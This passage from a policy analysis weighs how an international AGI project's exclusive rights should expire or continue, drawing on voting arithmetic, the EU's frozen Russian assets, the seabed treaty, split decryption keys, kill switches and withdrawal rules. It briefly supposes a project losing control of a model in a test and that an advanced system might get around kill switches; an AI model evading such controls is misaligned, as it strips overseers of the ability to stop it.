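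Supporters of an international project reply that several governments would be watching it. Forethought prefers such a project to a national one partly because the other members could resist if one government became authoritarian, and the kill switches and split model weights it proposes would give them a way to do so. These safeguards weaken the first premise, but they depend on whether the members keep disagreeing with one another and whether the project's officials find a way around the controls.

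The second premise is fairly safe during rapid progress, because the ban keeps outsiders from catching up. It would fail if the project stalled, and Forethought considers a future in which bottlenecks slow everyone down.

The hardest objection, which is to the third premise, is that a project that could ignore a vote could also ignore an expiry date. Default-expire therefore helps only while the project can influence some members but not defy all of them. With a two-thirds rule, the project needs the support of members with two-thirds of the votes to keep its rights under default-expire, but just over a third under default-continue. An expiry date also makes the breach obvious if the project carries on, and members don't first have to organise a coalition against it.

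If the fourth premise is true, it also counts against long terms. Five years could be far too long if AGI led to superintelligence within months. Expiry by default does nothing until the term ends, so anyone persuaded by this premise should also want short terms or an emergency power to stop the project.

Even if all four premises hold, the lapse may not disperse power. If the United States restarted fastest, a national lead with fewer checks would replace the supervised monopoly, which Forethought considers more dangerous. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several stakeholders access to frontier systems, and the members could do that without lifting the ban. The case for expiry by default is strongest when a lapse would leave power divided among several licensed developers.

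### The case for continuation by default

The argument for default-continue starts from the opposite danger, that a lapse would release something nobody can take back:

1. After a lapse, developers outside the project would learn to build frontier models.
2. Some would publish their models or fail to protect them from theft.
3. Nobody could recall the copies or the know-how.
4. Members who kept exclusivity by mistake could still end it at a later vote.

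On these premises, exclusivity should continue unless the members positively decide to end it.

The third premise has the best evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that once developers publish a model's weights, nobody can withdraw every copy. Hosting platforms can remove a model, which deters casual users, but determined users can find copies elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that users can remove these models' safeguards relatively easily and that the risks spread across borders. A treaty that restored the ban a year later could stop new training runs but not the use of models already in circulation.

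Know-how is a partial exception. Engineers can't unlearn a training method, but they may not be able to use it without large clusters of chips, which inspectors can find. So the premise is weaker for ideas than for finished models, and weakens further if outsiders need fewer chips each year to reach the same capabilities.

The first two premises depend on what follows a lapse. Under a licensing system, a state could let companies train models but forbid them to publish the weights. Theft would still be possible, and more developers would mean more targets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the leading open models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent benchmarks. Supporters of default-continue can cite this as a sign of how fast capabilities would spread after a lapse. Their opponents can reply that it shows how little secrecy achieves. But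 the gap arose in an open market, and a working ban might make it much wider.

The fourth premise contradicts the third premise of the case for expiry, because if the project might become impossible to remove, we can't assume that members will be able to correct a wrongful continuation. Waiting could also cause irreversible harm other than a coup. If competition would have produced a medical treatment five years earlier, ending exclusivity later does not help the patients who died in the meantime.

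### Irreversibility on both sides

Environmental economists have studied the same conflict. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck 1998), a government decides when to cut pollution. It can't recover money spent on new equipment, which is a reason to wait for better information, but the pollution may cause permanent damage, which is a reason to act early. Pindyck concludes that the overall effect on timing depends on the kind and amount of uncertainty. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* describes the same conflict in a model that includes both kinds of irreversibility.

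Pindyck's equations show how much irreversibility can raise the threshold for acting. In the basic version, a government spends money it can't recover to stop emissions, while the harm done by each unit of pollution fluctuates unpredictably. With a discount rate of 4%, no trend in the harm, and yearly fluctuations of about 20%, the government should wait until the harm is twice the level at which an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would favour acting. With fluctuations of 40%, it should wait until the harm is 3.7 times that level.

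The choice of default involves two risks, that ending exclusivity may be irreversible and that keeping it may entrench the holder's power. A drafter who considered only one of them would find a strong case for keeping exclusivity or an equally strong case for ending it, depending on which risk was left out.

The drafter has to estimate the size of both dangers. Suppose another five-year term has a 2% chance of making the project impossible to remove, while a lapse has a 10% chance of putting a dangerous model into permanent circulation. If entrenchment would be five times as harmful as the model's circulation, the expected losses are equal. If the chance of entrenchment is 4% instead, renewal has twice the expected loss of a lapse. Nobody has evidence that could reliably distinguish 2% from 4% for an organisation that doesn't exist.

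Irreversibility therefore belongs in the estimates of *C* and *L*, along with the ordinary harms of each mistake. It can be decisive for someone with firm views about one danger, but it can't settle the choice by itself when either mistake could be permanent.

### Four clauses in five situations

Combining the two defaults with two voting thresholds gives four possible clauses. The two under which exclusivity expires by default read: "Exclusivity ends on 31 December 2035 unless members with [more than half / at least two-thirds] of all votes renew it for five years. After it ends, others may develop AGI under licence." The two under which it continues by default read: "Exclusivity continues until members with [more than half / at least two-thirds] of all votes end it. Any member may call a vote at any time. After it ends, others may develop AGI under licence."

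Suppose one member has 40% of the votes, the cap that Intelsat's permanent agreement set, and six others have 10% each. The case where the large member dissents takes up two rows, because that member could be alone in wanting the rights to continue or alone in wanting them to expire.

| Situation | Expires, majority can renew | Expires, two-thirds can renew | Continues, majority can end | Continues, two-thirds can end |
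|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad agreement: 80% want to keep exclusivity | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Even split: 50% on each side | Ends | Ends | Continues | Continues |
| Large member wants to end it, everyone else to keep it | Continues | Ends | Continues | Continues |
| Large member wants to keep it, everyone else to end it | Ends | Ends | Ends | Continues |
| War prevents the meeting | Ends | Ends | Continues | Continues |
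| Hidden safety failure comes to light a year after a vote, and 60% now want to end exclusivity | Continues until 2040 | Continues until 2040 | Ends after a new vote | Continues |

When members broadly agree, the choice of clause hardly matters. For example, all four clauses would end exclusivity if 80% of members wanted that. If members split evenly or the meeting is cancelled, the default determines the outcome, whatever the threshold.

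The large member gets its way against everyone else only when a two-thirds rule is combined with the default it prefers. A simple majority rule removes that power from a member with 40% of the votes, but with Forethought's weights it would leave the United States in full control.

In the scenario for the last row, the project loses control of a model during a test and hides the incident. Members with 70% of the votes, unaware of this, want exclusivity to continue in 2035, so it does under all four clauses. When the members learn of the incident in 2036, the default-expire clauses make them wait for the next deadline, while default-continue with simple majority lets them end exclusivity at once. A fixed term is therefore sometimes less protective than a standing power to terminate, even though default-expire sounds stricter. The members might prefer to stop the project and keep the ban, but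 none of the four clauses allows that.

A drafter who thinks wrongly continuing exclusivity is much worse than wrongly letting it lapse has reason to choose expiry by default, with a two-thirds vote needed to renew. One large member could then end exclusivity by blocking renewal. If a wrongful lapse seems much worse, the drafter has reason to choose continuation by default, with a two-thirds vote needed to terminate, although one large member could then keep a failing project going. If the two errors seem about equally bad, a simple majority is the better starting point, as long as no single member holds a majority.

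### Several renewals in a row

Exclusivity that is likely to survive one renewal vote can still have a substantial chance of ending over several. If each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that five in a row all pass is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With five-year terms, exclusivity would have a 41% chance of ending within 25 years. For exclusivity to have a 90% chance of lasting through all five votes, each renewal would need about a 98% chance of passing.

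The votes would probably not be independent. Members who renewed once for good reasons may well do so again. If half of all possible projects were certain to win every vote and the other half had an 80% chance in each vote, the average chance of passing the first vote would still be 90%, but the average chance of passing all five would be 66%.

Some lapses would be the right outcome. If exclusivity should end at some point in the 25 years, repeated votes give members several chances to end it. But some renewals may fail by accident, because of an absent delegation or an unrelated quarrel, like those behind the e-commerce moratorium's first two lapses. If four in ten failures were accidents and a drafter could prevent them all, each renewal would have a 94% chance of passing, and five in a row would have a 73% chance.

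### Mixed designs

A short extension, like the two years in Finke's recommended agreement, is the simplest protection against accidental lapses. Finke also describes New START, which had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years. The extension took effect in February 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire. Russia later suspended its participation, so full cooperation ended while the extended treaty was still legally in force.

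An AGI clause could read: "If a motion to renew wins more than half of the votes but less than the required share, or if no vote takes place, exclusivity continues for six months. The members then vote again, and exclusivity ends unless they renew it." Without the limit of one extension, the project could continue through repeated temporary extensions without ever winning the required support. Even one extension weakens the deadline, because members will save their real concessions for the second vote. Messner and Polborn found that a group can be worse off when it has the option to postpone a decision than when it must decide at once.

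Moldovanu and Rosar suggest a more balanced version, in which either side must win by a set margin and a closer result leads to another vote. They quote Nigel Farage, a Leave campaigner, who said before the 2016 Brexit referendum that a 52–48 vote to remain in the European Union would be unfinished business, but that a two-thirds vote to remain would end the matter. In their model, this rule avoids the worst results of simple majority and makes the exact threshold less important. For exclusivity, a two-thirds vote either way could settle the matter for five years, and a closer result could bring another vote in one year. However, the model treats a clear vote to remain as permanent, which an AGI treaty should not copy if it is meant to be temporary.

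Low attendance is another reason to wait, because a two-vote lead is weaker evidence of majority support when fewer members have voted. In *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026) use the votes already cast to estimate what absent voters want. If four of nine members have voted 3–1, their formula gives about a 90% chance that a majority of all nine is in favour. If eight have voted 5–3, the majority is certain.

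Bhatt and colleagues tested their rule on Polkadot, a blockchain network whose token holders vote on spending and other proposals. With a 2% error tolerance, the rule would have decided the median referendum on day 11 of 28, and its decisions differed from the result at the deadline in fewer than 2% of cases. They assume, however, that when people vote is unrelated to how they vote. Governments may skip a vote to block a decision, so a renewal clause could use low turnout to trigger the extension but should not guess how absent governments would have voted.

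Thresholds that rise with each renewal would suit a drafter who expects the danger of entrenched power to grow. The first renewal might take five of nine votes, the next six and the one after that seven. If members are right 70% of the time, and continuation and lapse are equally likely to be the right choice before they vote, five votes are enough until wrongful continuation is 2.3 times as harmful as wrongful lapse. Six are enough until it is 12.7 times as harmful, so requiring seven implies that wrongful continuation is far worse. If members are right only 60% of the time, seven votes are already justified once wrongful continuation is more than 3.4 times as harmful, so rising thresholds make more sense when the evidence is poor.

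If the vote threshold rose with each renewal, everyone would know from the start which renewal was likely to fail, and companies could prepare for that date. Each increase would also let a smaller group block renewal and demand something in return for its votes. Shorter terms after the first renewal would address the same danger as rising thresholds without giving small groups this power.

Letting an exclusive developer's rights lapse in stages allows its members to learn from a limited opening. Finke imagines raising a compute limit in steps, and the members could do the same. They might license outside training runs up to 10²⁸ FLOP for two years, then up to 10²⁹, and lift the ban only after that. If inspectors lost track of the first licensed runs, the members could stop before the larger ones began. They still couldn't recall a model released during the first stage, so that stage would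 have to be small enough for the members to tolerate its worst result.

The drafter also has to decide what moves the process from one stage to the next. If each stage needs a new vote, opponents can halt the process halfway. If the stages follow automatically, the members may be unable to stop it after bad news. Automatic stages with a majority power to pause for a few months avoid both problems. A count of AI-related incidents would be an unreliable trigger. Finke cites a database that attributed 211 of the 370 incidents it recorded in 2025 to malicious actors, and someone who wanted to preserve the monopoly could cause incidents on purpose. A period with few incidents under the ban would also be weak evidence that outside development would be safe without it.

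Letting a minority of members terminate the right in an emergency addresses the hidden safety failure. Suppose that ignoring a real emergency would do 50 times as much harm as reacting to a false alarm. With nine members who are each right 70% of the time, and even odds that the emergency is real, three votes should be enough to act. If only one alarm in ten is real, the threshold should be four votes, and if only one in a hundred is real, it should be five, which is a majority. Giving a minority this power is therefore reasonable only after an independent warning, such as a report from the inspectors.

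The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, was an extreme case of minority termination, because notice from any one party ended it for all parties after two years. Japan gave notice in 1934. Withdrawal from an AGI treaty could have the same effect if the departing country were able to build AGI. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an agreement to limit AI, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Under an agreement with an exclusive developer, four months would leave the remaining members little time to decide whether to keep restraining themselves.

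A minority of members should be able to stop the project but not lift the ban on outside development. Otherwise, a few governments could release technology that nobody could recall. A clause might read: "If the inspectors report a serious loss of control, any three founders may suspend the project's training for 60 days. The suspension then ends unless a majority extends it. The ban on outside development stays in force throughout." Because the ban would remain, a founder hoping to restart its own programme would gain little from a false alarm. The other members would have two months to examine the evidence before voting on anything permanent.

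## Keeping the rule from being rewritten or ignored

A renewal clause with a sensible default and threshold can still fail in two ways. Members may find an easier way to get the result they want than winning the vote the clause requires, or the developer may continue after the deadline because nobody can stop it.

### The easiest way around the rule

Suppose exclusivity expires unless every member agrees to renew it, but two-thirds of the votes can amend the treaty. Members with two-thirds of the votes can then delete the expiry date over the objections of the rest. Supporters of exclusivity therefore need to meet only the lower of the renewal and amendment thresholds to extend it. If exclusivity instead continues by default, opponents need to meet only the lower of the termination and amendment thresholds to end it.

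Requiring the same share of votes to amend the rule as to renew exclusivity only partly protects the rule, because an amendment lasts longer than a renewal. Suppose each takes two-thirds of the votes, and support for exclusivity is 70% in 2035 and 55% in 2040. If the members renew for five years in 2035, exclusivity ends in 2040 because 55% is too few to renew it again. If the same 70% delete the deadline instead, exclusivity continues by default, and the 45% who oppose it in 2040 are too few to restore the deadline. A single vote when support is high can therefore lower the share needed to keep exclusivity from two-thirds to just over one-third.

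Deleting the deadline should therefore take more votes than renewing. The rule setting that higher threshold needs the same protection, or members with two-thirds of the votes could lower the threshold and then delete the deadline. A clause might read: "Members may change the deadline, the renewal threshold or this article only by four-fifths of all votes, in two votes held at least a year apart." The year's delay keeps a temporary majority from making exclusivity permanent in the weeks before a deadline.

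This protection makes drafting mistakes harder to correct. Suppose nine members consider a useful correction, and each has a 90% chance of accepting it, independently of the others. The correction has a 99% chance of passing if six must agree, 77% if eight must, and 39% if all nine must. A drafter should therefore make the deadline and the voting rules hard to change, but leave inspection methods and budgets easier to change.

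But some provisions that look technical can cancel the protected ones. The treaty text that Forethought drafted requires two-thirds of the votes for amendments. However, it leaves the compute threshold "up to" the project, and its list of major decisions doesn't include changing that threshold or approving a member's training run. Both would take only a simple majority, which the United States has alone if all equity carries votes.

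| Way to end or weaken exclusivity | Votes needed | Can the United States do it alone with 52%? |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the treaty to lift the ban | Two-thirds | No |
| Raise the compute threshold until the ban covers nothing | More than half | Yes |
| Approve frontier training by its own companies | More than half | Yes, if inspectors can verify that the model won't automate AI research |
| Block action against a breach | More than a third | Yes |

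The drafter could add the threshold and the approvals to the list of major decisions, or could limit their size, for example by letting ordinary decisions raise the threshold by no more than a factor of three between renewal votes.

When a rule is too rigid, members may abandon the whole agreement. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, required every state to consent to an amendment, and single states blocked proposals to let Congress tax imports. The Constitutional Convention of 1787 ignored that requirement, and its new constitution took effect among the ratifying states once nine of the 13 had approved it.

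### The European Union and Russia's frozen assets

The European Union (EU) recently replaced a unanimous renewal rule without amending it. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it froze about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets in Europe, most of them held at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. Kreilinger (2025) explains in *Article 122 TFEU* that the freeze was a foreign-policy sanction, so it lapsed unless all 27 governments renewed it every six months. Any one of them could have released the money by refusing to renew, and Hungary had threatened to do so.

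By late 2025 a lapse would have done more harm, because governments wanted to use the assets to support a large loan to Ukraine. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a new ban on returning the assets. Nine days later, on 12 December, the Council, in which the governments vote, adopted it by written procedure. The ban was based on Article 122(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows "measures appropriate to the economic situation" and requires only a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Hungary and Slovakia voted against, but they have about 3% of the population between them, too little to block the measure.

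| | Six-month sanctions rule | Regulation 2025/2600 |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | The freeze lapses | The freeze continues |
| To keep the freeze | All 27 governments must agree | No vote is needed |
| To end the freeze early or at renewal | One government withholds its consent at renewal | The Commission proposes it and a qualified majority agrees |

Under the new rule, 13 governments can keep the freeze by refusing to end it, and so can four with more than 35% of the population, such as Germany, France, the Netherlands and Denmark. The Commission can also keep it by proposing nothing. Before the Council changed the rule, any single government could end the freeze.

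The stated reasons are economic. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), the war had already reduced growth, and governments had spent more than €365 billion to soften the effect of high energy prices. Russia would probably spend any returned money on the war and on sabotage, cyberattacks and similar operations in Europe, causing further damage. The regulation calls its measures temporary. They are to end when Russia stops the war, pays Ukraine enough reparations to rebuild without harming the EU's economy, and has "objectively ceased" to pose a serious economic risk.

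Those conditions leave a gap that a drafter should avoid. Under Article 6 the measures "shall cease to apply" once the conditions are met, but the article also requires the Council to amend the regulation to wind the measures down, and it doesn't specify who certifies that the conditions have been met. The Commission must review the regulation every year, starting by 31 December 2026, but a finding that no danger remains does not by itself lift the ban.

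#### The legal dispute

Few people doubted that the governments also wanted to remove the veto. *EU freezes Russian assets so Hungary, Slovakia can’t veto use*, an Associated Press report in the South China Morning Post, describes this as the purpose of the decision. Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, called the decision unlawful. Belgium agreed to the regulation but reportedly joined Italy, Bulgaria and Malta in adding a statement that it should set no precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy.

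Til Leichsenring and Julia Popp set out the legal case against the regulation in Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025). The EU treaties forbid governments to use other powers to avoid foreign-policy procedures, and the courts choose between legal bases by a measure's main purpose. Because the new ban almost repeats the wording of the old sanction, Leichsenring and Popp doubt that the same freeze can punish Russia under one law and mainly protect Europe's economy under another. They add that other regulations adopted under Article 122(1) in response to the war had end dates, while this one has only a review.

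The Council answers that the war's economic and military effects cannot be separated. In a comment on the article, Bruno Immanuel Striebel objected more narrowly that the EU's highest court has not interpreted the relevant treaty article in its present form, and has sometimes allowed measures with foreign-policy aims under other powers. Leichsenring accepted both points but replied that such aims may not be the main ones. The argument about purpose is strong because the Commission proposed the ban as part of its plan for a loan to Ukraine. Chieze, in *The European Parliament’s Challenge to SAFE*, expects the Court of Justice to uphold a defence-loan scheme that also rests on Article 122.

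#### What courts and governments have done since

A week after the vote, EU leaders set aside plans to use the assets directly (Giumelli 2026, *Russia's Frozen Assets*). They agreed instead on a €90 billion loan to Ukraine through the EU budget. Leichsenring and Popp describe the frozen assets as security for the loan, so a court ruling against the regulation could weaken the loan too.

The Russian central bank sued on 27 February 2026, according to Interfax's *CBR challenges regulation blocking its assets in EU court* (2026). It argues that the regulation needed unanimity and breaches its property rights, its access to justice and sovereign immunity (O'Kane's *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026)). In October, ten months after the vote, the court was still deciding who could take part, and it let 12 governments join the case on the Council's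 side over the bank's objections (РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026)).

Hungary brought its own challenge to the freeze, recorded in the Council of the European Union's *Case before the General Court of the European Union Case C-186/26* (2026). Leichsenring and Popp think a challenge by an outvoted member has a better chance than Russia's. Hungary has since changed its government, and Euronews' *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge to Russian asset aid* (2026) contrasts the new government's expulsion of ten Russian diplomats with the previous government's approach. In November Hungary withdrew two related cases, but not its challenge to the freeze.

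Those related cases concerned profits from the assets. In June 2024 a committee of governments sent the first of these profits to Ukraine's armed forces. It denied Hungary a vote because Hungary had abstained on an earlier decision (РАПСИ, *Суд ЕС удовлетворил запрос Венгрии об отзыве жалоб по финансированию ВСУ*, 2026). Hungary sued over this too. In September 2026 the General Court dismissed the action because it had no jurisdiction over such foreign-policy decisions (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), and no court ruled on whether the committee could lawfully exclude Hungary.

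If the courts annul the freeze, Kreilinger expects them to keep its effects in place, probably to avoid a sudden release. An AGI treaty could not count on that, so it should specify in advance what happens during a dispute. It could also bar extensions made under other articles: "No decision under any other article may extend exclusivity past the deadline. Arbitrators shall decide any dispute about this sentence within 60 days."

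The governments wanted a way around the old rule because one government could have used it to release €210 billion against the wishes of 26 others. If a renewal clause gives a single member that much power, the rest will look for another legal basis. A two-thirds threshold may survive longer than unanimity because fewer members would need to get around it.

### The seabed treaty's three-quarters rule

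The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 originally had a way to break a deadlock over its seabed mining regime. Under Article 155, a review conference would meet 15 years after commercial production began and try to agree on changes by consensus. If it had not agreed after five years, three-quarters of the parties could adopt amendments during the following 12 months. Once three-quarters had ratified them, the amendments would bind every party, including those that had voted against them. Contractors would keep their rights under existing contracts.

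If production had begun in 2000, the conference would have met in 2015 and the vote could have taken place in 2020. Opponents of change risked losing their veto at the deadline, but no one faced a sudden lapse, because the old regime would have continued in the meantime.

Industrial states, whose companies had the money and technology for seabed mining, saw that developing countries might assemble three-quarters of the parties. President Reagan objected in 1982 that amendments could bind the United States without the Senate's consent, and his government refused to sign. Most other industrial states also did not join.

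The 1994 agreement on implementing the seabed part of the Convention removed this procedure. The Authority's Assembly may now review the regime at any time if the Council recommends a review, but the Council must agree to amendments by consensus before the Assembly can approve them, so any Council member can block a change. The agreement also reserved a Council seat for the world's largest economy, the United States, if it joined.

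Germany, Japan, France and Britain had joined by 1997, but the United States never ratified. The agreement made other concessions, such as ending the duty to transfer mining technology, so nobody can tell how much Article 155 mattered by itself. Still, the drafters of an AGI treaty should expect the same demand, because the countries whose participation matters most have the least reason to accept a rule that lets others change their obligations.

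One compromise is to let three-quarters of the members adopt new terms after a deadlock, but allow those who disagree to keep the old ones for a few years. This would work for profit shares but not for the ban, because a single country that kept a right to develop AGI could undo the ban.

### Switches and split keys

An amendment rule doesn't help if the developer ignores the result. Forethought proposes physical controls to address this: divided data centres, kill switches, and model weights that only six founders together can decrypt. The draft treaty text requires only the divided data centres. The kill switches and split weights are in the main proposal, so a government that signed the text as written would have neither.

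The key can be split using a well-understood method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The key is a point on a curve, and each founder receives a different point on that curve. Any six founders' points determine the curve and so reveal the key, but five reveal nothing about it. If four founders withheld their points, no one else could use the stored weights.

The harder problem comes after six founders agree, because a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and whoever controls the machine may then be able to copy it. Specialised hardware can make copying more difficult.

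| Breach after exclusivity expires | What the founders could do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The project keeps training outside the United States | Host governments cut the power or use the switches | They have to want to stop it |
| The project keeps training in the United States | Other founders use the switches | American engineers could disable or replace them |
| Someone tries to use the stored weights | Four founders withhold their parts of the key | Decrypted copies may already exist |
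| A contractor trains a similar model on its own chips | Nothing, with these tools | Stopping it takes inspections and control of chips |

The switches could therefore delay the United States, but probably not stop it permanently. A delay is useful if the other founders can use it to negotiate, withhold supplies or secure their own data centres, but of little use if the project already has a decisive lead, because its system might be capable enough to get around the switches before anyone used them.

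The founders' control over the keys also doesn't match their share of the votes. Any four founders could block decryption after a lawful vote to renew exclusivity, even with only a few per cent of the votes. Six founders could also decrypt the weights without the United States and run the model on the half of the computing power outside the country. The American government would probably object to that, so the treaty should require founders to release their parts of the key after a valid renewal and withhold them after expiry.

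Forethought does not specify how many founders it takes to use a kill switch. If one is enough, each founder can demand payment for not stopping an important training run. The risk of misuse is also higher. Suppose each of nine founders independently has a 2% chance per year of using the switch wrongly or letting a hacker use it. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 17%. If two founders must act together, the chance of misuse falls to about 1%.

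A more reliable design would make the chips stop by default. They would run only while they received a fresh authorisation, say every 30 days, and the founders would stop issuing these when exclusivity expired. The developer would then have to defeat the hardware to continue, whereas an ordinary switch works only if the founders act in time. However, a technical fault or a quarrel could halt the project by accident, and the chips may not stay secure for long against a government that physically possessed them.

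Founders might also hesitate to use their controls if hospitals and power grids depended on the project's models. Separate switches for training and for existing services would make it easier to enforce an expiry date without cutting anyone off. The founders would need to test both switches regularly to make sure they work.

### Withdrawal

Members who cannot end exclusivity by a vote or a switch can still try to leave the treaty. Forethought's draft has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may leave a treaty without such a clause only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The party must then give at least 12 months' notice. A member could argue that an interim arrangement implies this right, but others could dispute that.

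The Vienna Convention offers a better argument if the project ignores an expiry date. When one party's serious breach radically changes the position of all the others, any of them may suspend its own obligations. But only a state's breach counts, so the treaty should make members responsible for a project that continues on their territory without authority.

Leaving has the most effect when the departing member controls something the project needs. Forethought lists threats other countries could make to bring the United States into the project, such as withholding chips and chipmaking machines, closing their markets and banning their citizens from working on American AI. These countries could use the same threats to enforce expiry. The Netherlands, where the most advanced chipmaking machines are made, would have far more influence through these threats than through its votes. Its influence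 would shrink as the project accumulated chips, since machines already delivered would keep working.

For members without such influence, leaving can make matters worse. Suppose the countries that bought 23% of the equity leave in protest and nobody takes over their shares. The United States would then hold 67.5% of the remaining votes and could pass two-thirds decisions alone. The treaty could prevent this by still counting departed members' votes towards the total until the next renewal. Those votes would then favour the default, as absent votes do.

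If four founders left and kept their parts of the keys, the remaining five could not decrypt the weights. If the four had to hand their parts over, the project would lose only their money, staff and data centres. Members who want withdrawal to be a real check should let departing founders keep their parts until the others agree on a new division.

The most dangerous question is whether a country that leaves an AGI project is free to develop AGI itself. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and claimed the withdrawal took effect the next day, because it had served 89 days of a 90-day notice period in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the other parties have never agreed on North Korea's legal status under the treaty. A member of an AGI project could likewise learn methods from the project and use them after leaving.

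A withdrawal clause could let members leave the project while keeping them bound by the ban: "A member may leave the project on six months' notice. The ban on frontier training binds it until the ban ends for all members." Under Forethought's plan, a country that left on these terms could remain in good standing and keep its access to the project's AI and a small share of the profits, but it would lose its votes and its right to buy frontier chips. Members could then withdraw their money and support from a project they no longer trusted without starting a race. This would restrain the project only if losing members hurt it, so the right to leave is most useful early, while the project still depends on its members for chips, electricity and staff.
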